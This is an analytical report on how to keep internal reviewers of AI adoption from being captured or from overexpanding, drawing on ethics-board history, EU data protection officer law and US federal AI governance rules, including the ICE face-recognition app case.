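Research ethics provides an unusual experiment on lax review. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress how GAO investigators invented a company and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device resembled several of the FDA's examples of significant-risk products. The investigators sent a plan to test it on people to three independent review boards.

One board approved the plan 7–0 after minor edits and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely told this board that the FDA had cleared the device, and the board did not check the FDA's online database. The other two boards rejected the plan. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan, and a member of the other called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". But none of the three questioned the researcher's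 forged résumé and medical license.

ProPublica identified the approving board as Coast IRB, a Colorado company. Coast, which later closed, said it had trusted its members' professional credentials and had been "mistaken despite the best of intentions".

The test shows that a board can fail badly, but it is weak evidence of capture. The invented company had no history with Coast and applied no pressure, so carelessness explains the result at least as well. Three boards are also far too few to estimate a failure rate. One approval from three randomly chosen boards would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%, and GAO instead chose boards with lighter paperwork.

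Another part of the investigation comes closer to Stigler's concern. GAO invented a review board with no medical expertise and advertised it with the slogan "Fast Approval!" One real company sent it a plan for research involving surgery, and five more made inquiries. The companies may only have wanted speed. But when applicants can choose their reviewer, a lenient one is likely to attract more work, and a strict one may have to relax or lose customers. A university that lets departments share AI reviewers should therefore assign a reviewer to each case instead of letting departments choose.

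### Boards that belong to investors

GAO found that independent boards have since grown from reviewing 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 to 48% in 2021. The figures come from forms that researchers submit voluntarily, and the pandemic may have reduced the universities' share in the last two years. But the independent boards' share was already 41% in 2020, so the trend is probably real.

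Ownership became more concentrated over the same period. Private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, backed the merger of many small boards into two large companies, WCG and Advarra. In 2021 the two handled about 92% of the independent boards' share, or roughly 44% of all the drug research in the data. The independent boards' clients are often drug companies. Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that the pursuit of profit or speed might distract such boards from possible harm to participants. Three said a for-profit board may be more inclined to approve a study, and approve it quickly, to satisfy a client.

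Independent boards have a reasonable defense. They can pay their members and meet several times a week, while university boards rely largely on volunteers with other jobs. In GAO's small sample, two independent boards took about three weeks to reach final approval, while two boards attached to institutions took about 18 weeks. Their speed can therefore come from better staffing. Independent boards also described internal barriers against commercial pressure. Some forbid members to own shares in the company, keep sales staff out of board meetings, or prevent investors from seeing which studies are under review.

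University boards have conflicts too, since the university earns money from the research they approve. GAO cites a 2015 survey of board members at academic institutions. Among those who reported a conflict of interest, 25% had voted on a study in which they had one, although federal rules forbid it.

Inspection results do not establish which kind of board is better. FDA inspectors found faults serious enough for official action in 7% of their inspections of independent boards between 2010 and 2021, compared with 4% of all inspections. But inspectors check compliance with regulations, and there are no data on whether participants did worse under either kind of board. According to GAO, the FDA later calculated that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. The FDA now plans to inspect each independent board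 at least every five years. That seems sensible, because a bad decision-maker at a large board can affect far more people than one at a small hospital.

### What EU law does for data protection officers

EU privacy law tries to prevent capture by protecting the job of the reviewer, the data protection officer (DPO). As the EU's highest court set out in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), employers may not instruct DPOs on how to do their job, or dismiss or penalize them for doing it. Employers must also ensure that a DPO's other duties do not create a conflict of interest.

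In 2015 the German chipmaker X-FAB, its parent company and the parent's other German subsidiaries appointed the same employee, known in the case as FC, as their data protection officer, to make data protection uniform across the group. FC also chaired X-FAB's works council, which represents the company's employees. In 2017 a state data protection authority asked the companies to remove him, and they did. He sued, and X-FAB argued that the two posts were incompatible.

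The court held that a country may protect DPOs more strongly than EU law does, for instance by requiring a good reason for any dismissal. But national law may not protect an officer who lacks the necessary qualifications or has a conflict of interest. According to the law firm Matheson's *Two hats, many clashes*, a conflict exists if the officer also decides why and how the organization uses personal data, as chief operating and technology officers often do. Chairing a works council does not automatically create a conflict, according to the law firm FGvW's *Works Council Chairman and Data Protection Officer*, so the German courts had to decide whether it did in this case. Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled for X-FAB in June 2023.

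The Belgian data protection authority had applied the same principle in 2020, when it fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its DPO also headed compliance, risk management and audit. The decision shows that combining control functions can create a conflict of interest. A head of audit who is also the DPO decides how the audit department uses personal data and then has to judge that use.

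These cases show that regulators enforce the rules, but not that protected officers give better advice. Job security also doesn't reduce an officer's dependence on vendors for information or stop management from ignoring the officer's recommendations. Waldman's interviews suggest that companies can limit privacy staff without dismissing anyone.

### One officer to promote AI and police it

Many organizations want one person both to increase AI use and to control its risks, and US federal agencies give both jobs to their chief AI officers. Suppose the university's president has promised the trustees fifty AI uses by June. By May, the central AI officer has approved 48, and the ranking tool and one other doubtful case are waiting. If the officer approves both, the trustees will see that the target was met. If the officer rejects them, the trustees will see that it was missed, but they won't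 see any discrimination claim the rejections prevented.

The US Minerals Management Service had a similar problem. It collected revenue from offshore oil drilling and policed its safety. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, many people blamed capture by the oil industry, and the government broke up the agency. Moss and Carpenter report that the political scientist Christopher Carrigan found the industry did influence the agency, but that voters and elected politicians had also pushed it toward the industry by giving it potentially incompatible aims. If the university's president sets the AI officer a target that conflicts with careful review, replacing the officer with somebody more honest won't remove the conflict.

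Combining the jobs could, however, correct the excessive caution of a reviewer who gets only blame. An officer who also gets credit for what the ranking tool saves might weigh those savings sensibly against the risk of lawsuits. But this requires the university to notice both, and savings usually appear long before lawsuits.

The European conflict rule suggests dividing the work. One officer can find promising uses, train staff and approve low-risk cases. Someone who did not choose the tool and has no adoption target should approve and monitor high-risk cases. The data protection officer (DPO) could advise and monitor, but an organization that asks its DPO to choose AI tools and decide how they use personal data is likely to create the conflict the law forbids.

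### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reporting line | From the manager who wants approval | The new boss wants fast adoption too |
| Outside members | From colleagues and superiors | They rarely attend, or depend on staff for facts |
| Rotation | From long friendships and loyalties | The reviewer leaves just after learning the work |
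| Published waivers | From anyone who needs a quiet exception | Nobody reads them |
| Audit | From anyone, after the fact | The auditor checks the forms and ignores the decisions |

A separate reporting line is the most common remedy, and the least an organization should do. RTX's outside compliance official could report problems directly to the State Department, which is a stronger safeguard than reporting to the chief executive. But the official was one part of a large settlement, so it is hard to tell how much difference the reporting line made.

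The evidence for outside members is mixed. Moss and Carpenter describe research at the US Department of Transportation in which state and local officials who commented on proposed rules were a useful counterweight to business. An ethics board can vote without its required outside member, though some boards in GAO's sample have their own rules requiring that member to be present. Outside experts can also have ties to the industry, so a professor who consults for the AI vendor would be a poor choice.

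Rotating reviewers is a plausible remedy, but Moss and Carpenter do not review it. It could also give a manager a polite way to remove a troublesome reviewer. A fixed term of, say, four years would limit both capture and this misuse of rotation, because the reviewer would have to leave eventually but nobody could make them leave sooner.

The evidence that publicity matters is better. Moss and Carpenter cite studies in which US mine safety regulators enforced the rules more aggressively after widely reported disasters, and legislators changed their usual votes after journalists exposed a problem. A list of waivers is much less dramatic than a mine disaster, but if the university shows every department who received a waiver and why, a department that met the requirement at some expense will probably complain about one that was excused from it.

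Audits of reviewers should test their decisions directly. SACHRP calls inspections, accreditation and training "proxies for quality and effectiveness" in ethics review. GAO tested an actual decision by submitting a fake device, and found a fault that a check of the board's paperwork could easily have missed. The university could test its reviewers in the same way with fictional AI use cases, especially if it slipped them unannounced into reviewers' ordinary work, but these would catch careless reviewers as well as captured ones. To look for capture specifically, the university could submit the same flawed proposal once under a junior manager's name and once under a powerful dean's, and compare the decisions.

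### Forty captured reviewers or one

One argument for having several reviewers comes from the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, who showed that dividing information between regulators can make collusion more expensive, because no single regulator knows enough to grant the whole favor. A central reviewer is also worth more to a vendor. Suppose a vendor earns $50,000 from each department that adopts its tool, and must spend $60,000 on free training and sales visits to win over a reviewer. The vendor would lose money winning over a separate reviewer in each of forty departments. But one central reviewer who decides for all forty is worth $2 million, so the vendor could spend 33 times as much on that person and still make a profit.

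The argument is weaker when reviewers lack expertise. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that in complex industries even honest regulators may have to rely on firms for information. Moss and Carpenter add that splitting the work could make this dependence worse. Forty part-time AI reviewers who all read the same vendor's brochure may make the same mistake even if no one spends $60,000 to influence them. A central team is more likely to have someone who can test the product.

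A department's manager can also influence a reviewer without a sales budget, because the manager already controls the reviewer's pay and promotion. This makes capture within departments the more likely danger for uses such as the ranking tool, where the manager gains and outsiders bear most of the harm. Protecting one central reviewer also takes less time than protecting forty departmental ones. If an outside member takes 100 hours a year, the university needs 100 hours for one board and 4,000 for forty.

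But capture of a central office does wider damage. When FC's two roles conflicted, every company that had appointed him had to replace its data protection officer at once. If managers capture ten of forty departmental reviewers, the other thirty can still object, and an auditor can compare their decisions with those of the captured ten. If managers capture a central office, an auditor can't make that comparison unless departments keep some reviewers of their own.

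The best protection for high-risk uses is therefore a central reviewer who is independent of both the department and the executive with the adoption target, and a departmental reviewer who can object publicly. If managers capture 30% of departmental reviewers and the central reviewer has a 10% chance of being captured, a bad use gets past both 3% of the time, provided the two risks are independent. If pressure to meet the president's adoption target compromises the central reviewer and the departmental reviewers together, the figure rises to 10% and the second reviewer adds no protection. In that case, the central reviewer should report to the trustees' audit committee, and the president should have no say in the reviewer's pay.

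## Empire-building by central offices and by departments

The independence that protects an AI office from capture also makes its growth harder to limit. If the office answers only to the trustees' audit committee, it can request more staff and claim more cases every year, and the trustees may not know enough to refuse. Departments can also expand too far, by hiring AI teams and signing contracts they don't need.

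### Why an office might grow too large

In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, William Niskanen (1968) assumed that the heads of government bureaus seek the largest budget they can get. Their pay, power, reputation and ability to make changes in the public interest tend to rise with the budget. A bureau also offers its whole output for a whole budget instead of selling each unit separately, so its funder has to take everything or nothing. The bureau can therefore expand until its total cost equals its total benefit.

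Suppose each AI review costs the university $2,000. The most useful review of the year is worth about $3,000, and each additional review is worth $10 less than the one before. The office should stop after 100 reviews, which are worth about $250,000 and cost $200,000. Niskanen's bureau head would carry out 200, which are worth about $400,000 and cost $400,000, so the second hundred would cancel the $50,000 gain from the first.

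An auditor might find nothing wrong with this office, because it does each review at the lowest possible cost. The problem is that it does the last hundred at all. If new software then cut the cost to $1,000 per review, the office would expand to 300 reviews and could get a budget of $450,000 for work that costs $300,000. Niskanen argued that a bureau in that position has no reason to find out its lowest possible cost, let alone reveal it.

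In a 1971 book, Niskanen concluded that most bureaus are too large and grow too fast. He had already criticized reformers for merging bureaus that do similar work, since a merger removes competition. A university that replaces ten departmental review boards with one AI office may save on fixed costs, as Wagner's figures for ethics boards suggest. But it also loses the departmental boards as a comparison that could show the new office is expensive.

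The argument is weaker if the funder can refuse part of the package. For example, a university president who knows roughly what reviews are worth can pay for only the first hundred. On the other hand, an AI office's budget leaves out much of its burden on the university, because departments spend time filling in forms and waiting for answers.

In *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (1985), the political scientist Patrick Dunleavy objected that Niskanen was vague about what officials want. Niskanen also used "budget" both for the money a bureau spends on itself and for all the money in its program. The difference is large for an AI office that has five staff and controls $20 million of contracts. In a 1991 book, Dunleavy argued that senior officials often prefer a small, prestigious office with interesting work, close to the people in power, and so try to pass routine work to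 others.

Dunleavy's article cites figures that fit this view. The number of US federal employees rose only from 2.24 million to 2.48 million in the two decades after 1959. But the share of employees in the bottom four of 18 pay grades fell from 40% to 21% by 1978, while the share in the top five rose from 6.5% to 14%. Better office technology could explain part of that shift.

His more specific example is British public housing, where local councils' own architects designed half the homes at the height of the building boom in 1966–67. By 1973 the program had shrunk by half, but their share had risen to three-quarters. Birmingham's architects had gone from drafting and supervising contracts to designing most of the council's housing, so they had better work in a smaller program.

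An AI office could follow Dunleavy's pattern by keeping strategy and the difficult cases for itself and sending departments a forty-page form for the rest. The office would stay small. If it still decided the cases departments handled, it would have delegated only the paperwork, though on an organization chart it would look as if it had delegated judgment too.

The economist Michael Jensen described a corporate version in 1986. He defined free cash flow as the money left after a company has funded every project worth its cost. Shareholders would be better off getting this money back, but managers tend to spend it on growth, which brings them power and often higher pay. Rewarding middle managers with promotions adds to the pressure to grow, because growth creates more senior posts. Jensen's main example was the oil industry, which kept spending heavily on exploration despite poor returns.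 He favored debt as a remedy because interest payments force managers to pay out the cash.

Jensen's argument applies to departments at least as well as to central offices. A department with money left near the end of the budget year may hire an AI team because it would otherwise lose the money. Letting it carry the surplus into the next year would weaken that motive.

### How ethics boards grew

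The best-documented case of a growing internal review office is the IRB. According to the sociologist Sarah Babb's *Regulating Human Research* (2020), faculty volunteers typically ran a university's board with one clerical assistant until about the late 1990s. In a 2007 survey, more than half the respondents had at least three full-time staff in their IRB office, and some had nine or more. In another survey that year, the median academic medical center spent $781,224 a year on its board, with salaries the largest item.

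The paid staff also took over decisions. At most research institutions, they now decide whether a study is exempt and what researchers must change before the board sees it. When Babb, who had served on Boston College's board, applied to do the research for her book, staff approved it without any faculty member taking part.

Babb gives good reasons for the change. The rules had become complicated, federal auditors wanted a precise record of every step, and volunteers had other jobs. But most of the fifty or so people she interviewed were current or former IRB administrators, who would probably call the growth of their own profession necessary.

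The boards' scope also grew. A group at the University of Illinois led by C.K. Gunsalus, a professor of law and medicine, called this "mission creep" in a report that grew out of a 2003 conference. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Boards that oversee human-subject research need overhaul*, the group complained that universities had extended the rules from federally funded studies to unfunded ones, and that many applied medical procedures to surveys and interviews. An English professor faced an investigation for writing an autobiographical essay without the board's approval.

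Schrag (2009), in *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*, also dates IRBs' growing assertiveness toward the humanities and social sciences to the late 1990s. Bledsoe, Sherin and colleagues (2007), in *Regulating Creativity*, found that by 2006 a Tennessee school district's science fair seemed to impose IRB duties even on kindergartners.

Gunsalus's group wanted boards to concentrate on the most dangerous research and leave journalism and oral history to alternatives such as departmental review. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, Gunsalus proposed in a separate paper that departments oversee survey research and informational interviews, with a complaint system for misconduct. This resembles the mixed arrangement for AI.

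Change came slowly. Five years after the report, Esther Thorson, a journalism dean at the University of Missouri, had reached an agreement with her university's review board but still heard from colleagues elsewhere who were struggling with theirs. In *Combating 'mission creep' in IRB review*, she called it "a fairly horrendous problem" nationally.

### Ambition or fear?

Niskanen's theory would explain this growth by ambition, but universities also had reason to fear federal penalties. Between 1998 and 2002, HHS, the US health department, suspended or restricted research at eight major hospitals and universities, including Duke and Johns Hopkins, over failures in their review practices, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. When Babb visited the federal office in charge, it had 22 employees for more than ten thousand boards, and it usually audited a board only after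 learning of a problem. Even so, a suspension could stop millions of dollars of research, and the government had not fully defined compliance, so universities adopted the most cautious reading of the rules.

Bledsoe and nine coauthors, most of whom had worked with or for Northwestern University's boards, concluded that anxiety about losing federal money probably drove the expansion more than concern about abuses did. They knew of no reports that social science was becoming more harmful. They also did not blame anyone's ambition, though people who have served on review boards may tend to think well of their colleagues.

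Babb's comparison between institutions also seems to support fear as the explanation. IRB offices grew fastest where federal biomedical funding was largest, and much less at liberal arts colleges, which had little sponsored research for the government to suspend. But universities with large grants also had more money for hiring. The two explanations are also hard to separate by date, because the NIH budget doubled from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, almost exactly when the crackdown took place.

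Better evidence would come from what an office does when it can safely give up a duty. An office acting out of fear should gladly drop it, while Niskanen's bureau head would try to keep it. Babb reports that IRB and other research administrators later led a movement for a more flexible approach to social research. This counts against Niskanen's theory, but it fits Dunleavy's as well as it fits fear, because an ambitious official might also want to shed routine work such as checking a sociologist's interview questions.

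Budget requests would also help explain why an office grew. If the university's lawyers pressed for more reviewers just after the government suspended research at a similar university, fear is the likely cause. Ambition is more likely if the head of the office proposed new duties in a year without such suspensions. A researcher could also compare equally funded universities with and without a close neighbor under suspension. If only those with a suspended neighbor expanded their offices, money alone could not explain the growth.

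The right remedy depends on whether the office keeps cases out of fear or ambition. Cutting a frightened office's budget will probably lengthen the queue, because the office will still refuse to release any cases. It would be better to promise in writing that nobody will blame a reviewer for harm from a use case that the office had properly released as low-risk. An ambitious office might welcome the promise and keep the cases anyway, so the promise is also an easy way for the university to find out which motive it is dealing with.

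### Are AI offices too big or too small?

In the survey by Sentinella and colleagues in spring 2024, 64% of people working on AI governance considered their organization's budget for it insufficient, and 18% considered it sufficient. Only ten of 671 respondents expected to need no additional staff in the next year. These answers alone can't distinguish a shortage from empire-building, because Niskanen's bureau heads would give the same ones.

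The breakdown by budget is more useful because it shows that respondents didn't simply want more money regardless of how much they had. Where the AI governance budget was between $100,000 and $1 million, 70% called it insufficient. Where it exceeded $5 million, only 31% did, and 62% said they had enough. Just 8% of organizations were recruiting AI governance professionals, though others may have planned to retrain existing staff. Most central offices were therefore probably too small in 2024, but a hub with more than a hundred staff, the upper end of what BCG describes, could still be wasteful.

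The survey also suggests that several offices may be claiming the same AI governance work. More than half of respondents expected privacy to take on more of it, and more than half expected the same of legal and compliance, of security, and of IT. Among organizations that did not yet use AI, 30% were already working on how to govern it. This could be sensible preparation, or four offices could be duplicating work by each writing their own questionnaire.

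Duplication among departments is harder to measure, partly because the spending is spread across separate budgets. Suppose eight departments each hire two people, at $150,000 a year each, to build an AI assistant. That costs $2.4 million a year, while a shared team of five would cost $750,000. But the $1.65 million difference is waste only if the shared team's assistant would serve the departments about as well. A clinic and a marketing team, for example, may need very different assistants.

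Low returns are not proof of empire-building either. At Johnson & Johnson, a small share of AI use cases produced most of the value, a pattern one would expect both from honest experiments and from departments collecting projects. But experiments end, so a department that has started twelve AI pilots and stopped none is probably no longer experimenting. Unused licenses are another warning sign, particularly if the department asks for more.

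### Four signs in an AI review office

An organization can look for similar signs in its central office. Each also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Example from ethics review | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Few reviews change anything of substance | Most changes in the veterans' study were editorial | Departments fix their proposals before submitting them |
| The cost of each useful review rises | The median medical center's board cost $781,224 a year | The new cases are harder |
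| The remit grows without new risks | Boards claimed authority over oral history | A familiar tool has gained new powers |
| Low-risk cases take a long time | One study of stored samples waited 2.5 years | Applicants send incomplete answers |

Suppose the university's AI office reviews 400 use cases a year at $2,000 each, and 48 of the reviews lead to a substantive change, such as a new test or a ban on some kind of data. The average cost per change is about $16,700. The next year the office adds 200 low-risk cases, of which four lead to a change. The cost per review is still $2,000, and the average cost per change rises only to about $23,100, but each change among the new cases costs $100,000. The university should therefore evaluate the newest part of the office's remit separately. It should also consider whether one of the four changes prevented a very expensive mistake.

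A low rate of changes can also mean that review works as a deterrent. The university could test this by telling a random half of low-risk applicants, before they write their proposals, that nobody will review the proposals. If this group's AI uses cause no more trouble than the other group's, the reviews were achieving little. This experiment would be too dangerous for high-risk cases.

A review may lead to changes and still overlook more important problems. Relias Media's *‘Reimagining’ the IRB Model for the 21st Century* cites a 2013 study of how 20 boards handled 104 protocols, in which half the reviews did not compare risks with benefits. Similarly, an AI office could correct the wording of every application without considering whether the ranking tool's benefits justify its legal risk.

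The university can ask what prompted each extension of the remit. An assistant that could previously only draft emails but can now send them poses a new risk. Requiring approval for pictures on lecture slides is harder to justify unless those pictures have caused problems.

The 2.5-year wait in the table comes from IFP's interviews. A rare-disease study used only samples already in a biobank, which would normally qualify it for a light review. The university discouraged the researchers from writing their own application and made them use an "IRB writer" on its staff, who took six months to produce a draft. The researchers then received contradictory edits, all of which had to go back through the same writer. An independent board told IFP that the study would almost certainly have been exempt, and that the determination would have cost $1,105 and taken about a week. IFP wants to change the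 system and may have picked an extreme case, but a university could easily create the same bottleneck by letting only its AI office fill in AI applications.

### Checks, and what they put at risk

**Deadlines with default approval** let a department go ahead if the office doesn't decide within, say, 30 days. This gives a slow office a strong reason to hurry or to let trivial cases through without review. But if 50 cases arrive each month and the office can decide only 40, ten go ahead unexamined, and a department can improve its chances by applying in the busiest month. Reviewers may also learn to restart the waiting period by asking another question. Default approval is reasonable for low-risk cases. When the office misses the deadline on a high-risk case, the case should go to a senior manager outside the office who has no stake in the tool.

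Expiry dates force the central office to defend each rule again, but they can also remove rules that work. If no patient record has leaked for three years, somebody may conclude that the rule on patient records is unnecessary, when the rule is the reason none has leaked. An office with forty rules that expire every two years also has to find time to reconsider twenty a year, so it may renew them all without much thought.

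Silberman and Kahn found that the United States had no national system for gathering evidence on how ethics review affects research, which makes it hard to tell a slow board from a careful one. They also found boards that asked for conflicting revisions to identical protocols. An AI office could publish the number of cases, the waiting time and the share of reviews that changed something, separately for each level of risk. Staff might try to improve these numbers by approving cases too quickly, so the university could also publish the office's results on fictional use cases with planted faults.

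IFP complains that researchers have no formal way to appeal a board's decision, and most of those it interviewed would criticize their own board only anonymously, for fear of retaliation. Appeals to a different reviewer would help, but mainly by correcting wrong rejections, because departments appeal rejections and hardly anyone appeals an approval. Suppose an AI office wrongly rejects ten uses and wrongly approves ten. If departments win half of their appeals against the wrong rejections, five wrong rejections remain, along with all ten wrong approvals. Appeals therefore make the office more lenient overall unless other departments, or representatives of the people affected, can also challenge approvals.

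IFP's own proposal goes furthest, letting federally funded researchers choose any properly constituted and registered review board and requiring their university to accept the board's ethical judgment. The university could still decline to host a study for reasons such as missing facilities or a legal conflict. If it believed the outside board had approved something unethical, it could complain to federal regulators, and the study would pause. Universities would also have to stop paying for their boards out of the overhead charges on grants, so that researchers could see the price of review.

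IFP's evidence for faster outside review is suggestive. In a trial of flu vaccines for heart patients, hospitals that handed review to a central board got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 at the others. But the hospitals using the central board had higher initial costs, and some repeated parts of the review themselves. The trial also shows the effect of a shared board, not of competition between boards. IFP compares an independent board's published review times with those of a single veterans' hospital from 2009 to 2011. It found that independent boards charge companies about as much as universities do for a first review, and more for later ones.

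Competition may also reward leniency. IFP replies that every board must follow the same federal rules and that a failed audit can put a board out of business. But Coast IRB approved GAO's fake device under those rules, and federal inspections are rare, so this is only partly reassuring. IFP would add spot checks and possibly compulsory accreditation. Yet it rejects using more audits to reform the universities' boards, because the government lacks the capacity. The two positions are consistent only if inspectors concentrate on the few independent boards that review a large share of studies, as IFP suggests.

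Letting university departments choose their own AI reviewers would work best where the department that chooses would also suffer from a badly done review. This is true of the marketing team's survey summaries but not of the personnel office's ranking tool. The university could therefore let departments choose reviewers for low-risk cases and assign reviewers for the rest. Charging a department $2,000 for a review would also give it a new reason not to mention the tool at all. The university could show departments the price without charging them, though they would then have less reason to look for a cheaper reviewer.

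## US federal agencies: central minimum rules for AI in operation

The US government probably runs the largest documented trial of a central minimum standard for internal AI use. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, writes the minimum rules. Agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) apply them and leave many decisions to their own bureaus, such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

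The current rules are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). In April 2025 it replaced *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), issued by the Biden administration a year earlier. The Trump administration kept the chief AI officers, the yearly inventories and most of the safeguards.

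The biggest change was in which uses need those safeguards. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the old rules covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes for people's rights or safety. The new ones cover "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision. M-25-21 excludes national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow its minimum practices.

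### Who decides what

Each agency had 60 days to name a chief AI officer. The officer promotes AI use, advises the head of the agency, keeps the inventory and sets up the process for identifying high-impact uses. An agency may give the job to an existing official, such as its chief information officer, if that person knows AI well. Larger agencies also need a governance board. The agency's second-ranking official chairs the board, and the chief AI officer is vice-chair. Its members must include people responsible for security, budget, law, privacy and civil rights.

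| Decision | OMB | Agency's center | Bureau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Defines high-impact AI and the minimum practices | Adds its own policies | – |
| Triage | Can ask why a listed use is exempt | Sets the process and can overrule a low rating | Usually proposes the rating |
| Approving | No role | Arranges an independent review | An accountable official signs for the risk |
| Granting a waiver | Receives a report within 30 days | The chief AI officer decides and cannot delegate | Makes the case |
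| Monitoring | Collects the inventory and may hold reviews | Sets the process and tracks high-impact uses | Watches the system at work |
| Stopping | Requires it if a use does not comply | Oversees compliance | Switches the system off |

The last column shows only the likely arrangement, because OMB lets each agency choose the officials. OMB wants people at "the lowest appropriate level" to accept risks, preferably those responsible for the program's results. These people probably know the work well, but they also want the program to succeed.

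OMB's memorandum M-25-21 names the officer who may grant a waiver but does not specify who must switch off a system that breaks the rules. It also sets no penalty for an agency that keeps such a system running.

### What counts as high-impact

A use of AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on civil rights and privacy, access to programs such as housing or employment, access to critical government services, health and safety, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets. OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact when their output is a principal basis for a decision or action. They include medical diagnosis, decisions about benefits, face recognition by police, and federal hiring.

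Having a human reviewer does not automatically remove a use from the category. A listed tool can still fall outside it if the tool's output is not a principal basis for the decision. "Principal basis" is a standard rather than a rule in Kaplow's sense, so whoever applies it has to decide what counts in each case.

High-impact uses must meet seven minimum practices:

- The agency tests the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects real conditions. If the vendor won't share the model, the agency can send it queries and study the answers.
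- It writes an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose, data, costs and effects on rights. A reviewer from the agency who did not help develop the AI comments on the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.
- It monitors the AI after deployment, with periodic checks by people.
- It trains operators on the particular system.
- It provides suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
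- It gives people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
- It lets users and the public comment, where appropriate.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document these practices or stop the use.

### Easier exits than a waiver

Agencies can avoid some or all of the seven practices without ending the use, and the work this takes varies a good deal.

| Route | Who decides | Main conditions |
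|---|---|---|
| Ruling that a listed use is not high-impact | An "appropriate agency official" | Written explanation to the chief AI officer; public summary |
| Pilot | Chief AI officer | Limited scale and duration; a choice to opt out, when possible |
| Waiver | Chief AI officer | Written risk assessment; report to OMB; yearly renewal; public summary |

To grant a waiver, the officer must also find that meeting the requirement would make people less safe or less protected overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Some agencies are stricter, such as the National Archives, which allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review.

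OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to report waivers even for AI uses they keep secret. An agency must publish how many of these uses have waivers and how many requirements it waived for each.

Agencies have mostly taken the easier route of ruling that a use is not high-impact, rather than waiving the rules. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts 110 uses that agencies presumed high-impact but then ruled were not. When FedScoop looked for waivers in April 2026, it found very few. In one that it describes, the Department of Energy waived the independent review for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had also labeled the tool not high-impact, which would make the waiver unnecessary.

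A low number of waivers is therefore weak evidence that agencies are meeting the minimum rules. Anyone checking compliance would learn more from the 110 exemptions.

### A face-recognition app

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE and another DHS bureau, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), use to identify people. An agent photographs somebody, and the app compares the face with government records. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) describes agents photographing protesters and observers without permission.

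The app was easy to classify because biometric identification by law enforcement is on OMB's high-impact list, and both bureaus rated it high-impact. ICE should therefore have tested the app and assessed its effects before deployment, though M-25-21 gave agencies a year to document compliance.

ICE started using the app on May 20, 2025, about seven weeks after OMB issued the rules, according to DHS AI Explorer, a website that displays the department's inventory. The app had an authorization to operate, the security approval that federal computer systems need. But ICE listed the testing, impact assessment, independent review and fail-safe as "in-progress". FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that in January 2026, after agents had used the app for eight months, ICE still had no appeal process for people who wanted to contest a result.

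ICE also states in its entry that it did not train, test or evaluate the underlying models. CBP uses them through the vendor NEC, and ICE gets access through CBP. But face recognition performance can vary by setting, and ICE could have tested the app without seeing the models, for example by photographing volunteers on a street at night and counting the wrong matches.

By April 3, ICE had to finish the practices, get a waiver or stop using the app. FedScoop reported later that month that the app was still in use and that DHS had not updated its inventory. DHS posted an update in July that generally filled in the safeguards for high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, asked what happened with such uses between April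 and July. The inventory doesn't show this, so the public can't tell whether the app complied by the deadline.

### What the inventories count

Agencies reported 710 AI uses in 2023. According to FedScoop, they reported 2,133 for 2024 and more than 3,600 for 2025. The increase from 2024 to 2025 overstates the growth in actual use, because NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425 mainly by starting to include research and development projects. The total rose by 69% with NASA and by about 50% without it.

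The 2025 figure also leaves out many uses. The Defense Department and intelligence agencies do not report individual uses, and OMB lets other agencies report 20 common kinds of use collectively, including drafting documents, summarizing reports and writing code. A department can therefore list AI drafting once even if thousands of its staff do it. High-impact uses must always be listed individually.

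| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All reported uses | 2,133 | About 3,600 |
| Uses in the higher-risk category | 351 | 445 |
| Higher-risk share | 16.5% | 12.3% |
| Higher-risk share without NASA (approximate) | 17% | 14% |

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, according to Government Executive (2026). The VA's uses include a tool that summarizes clinical data and a voice assistant for call centers. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reported more AI uses than any other agency but very few high-impact ones, which is surprising for a department responsible for public health.

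### Did agencies meet the deadline?

Many agencies missed the M-25-21 deadline, which was the second for much the same requirements. Under the earlier memo, M-24-10, OMB gave agencies an extra year to bring 206 uses into compliance, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. M-25-21 then set a new deadline for all agencies, this time without a procedure for extensions.

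FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the new deadline. The Department of Labor reported that it had met the requirements and had paused or ended any use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has more high-impact uses than any other agency, filled in the safeguard fields for all 90 that were deployed, and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them.

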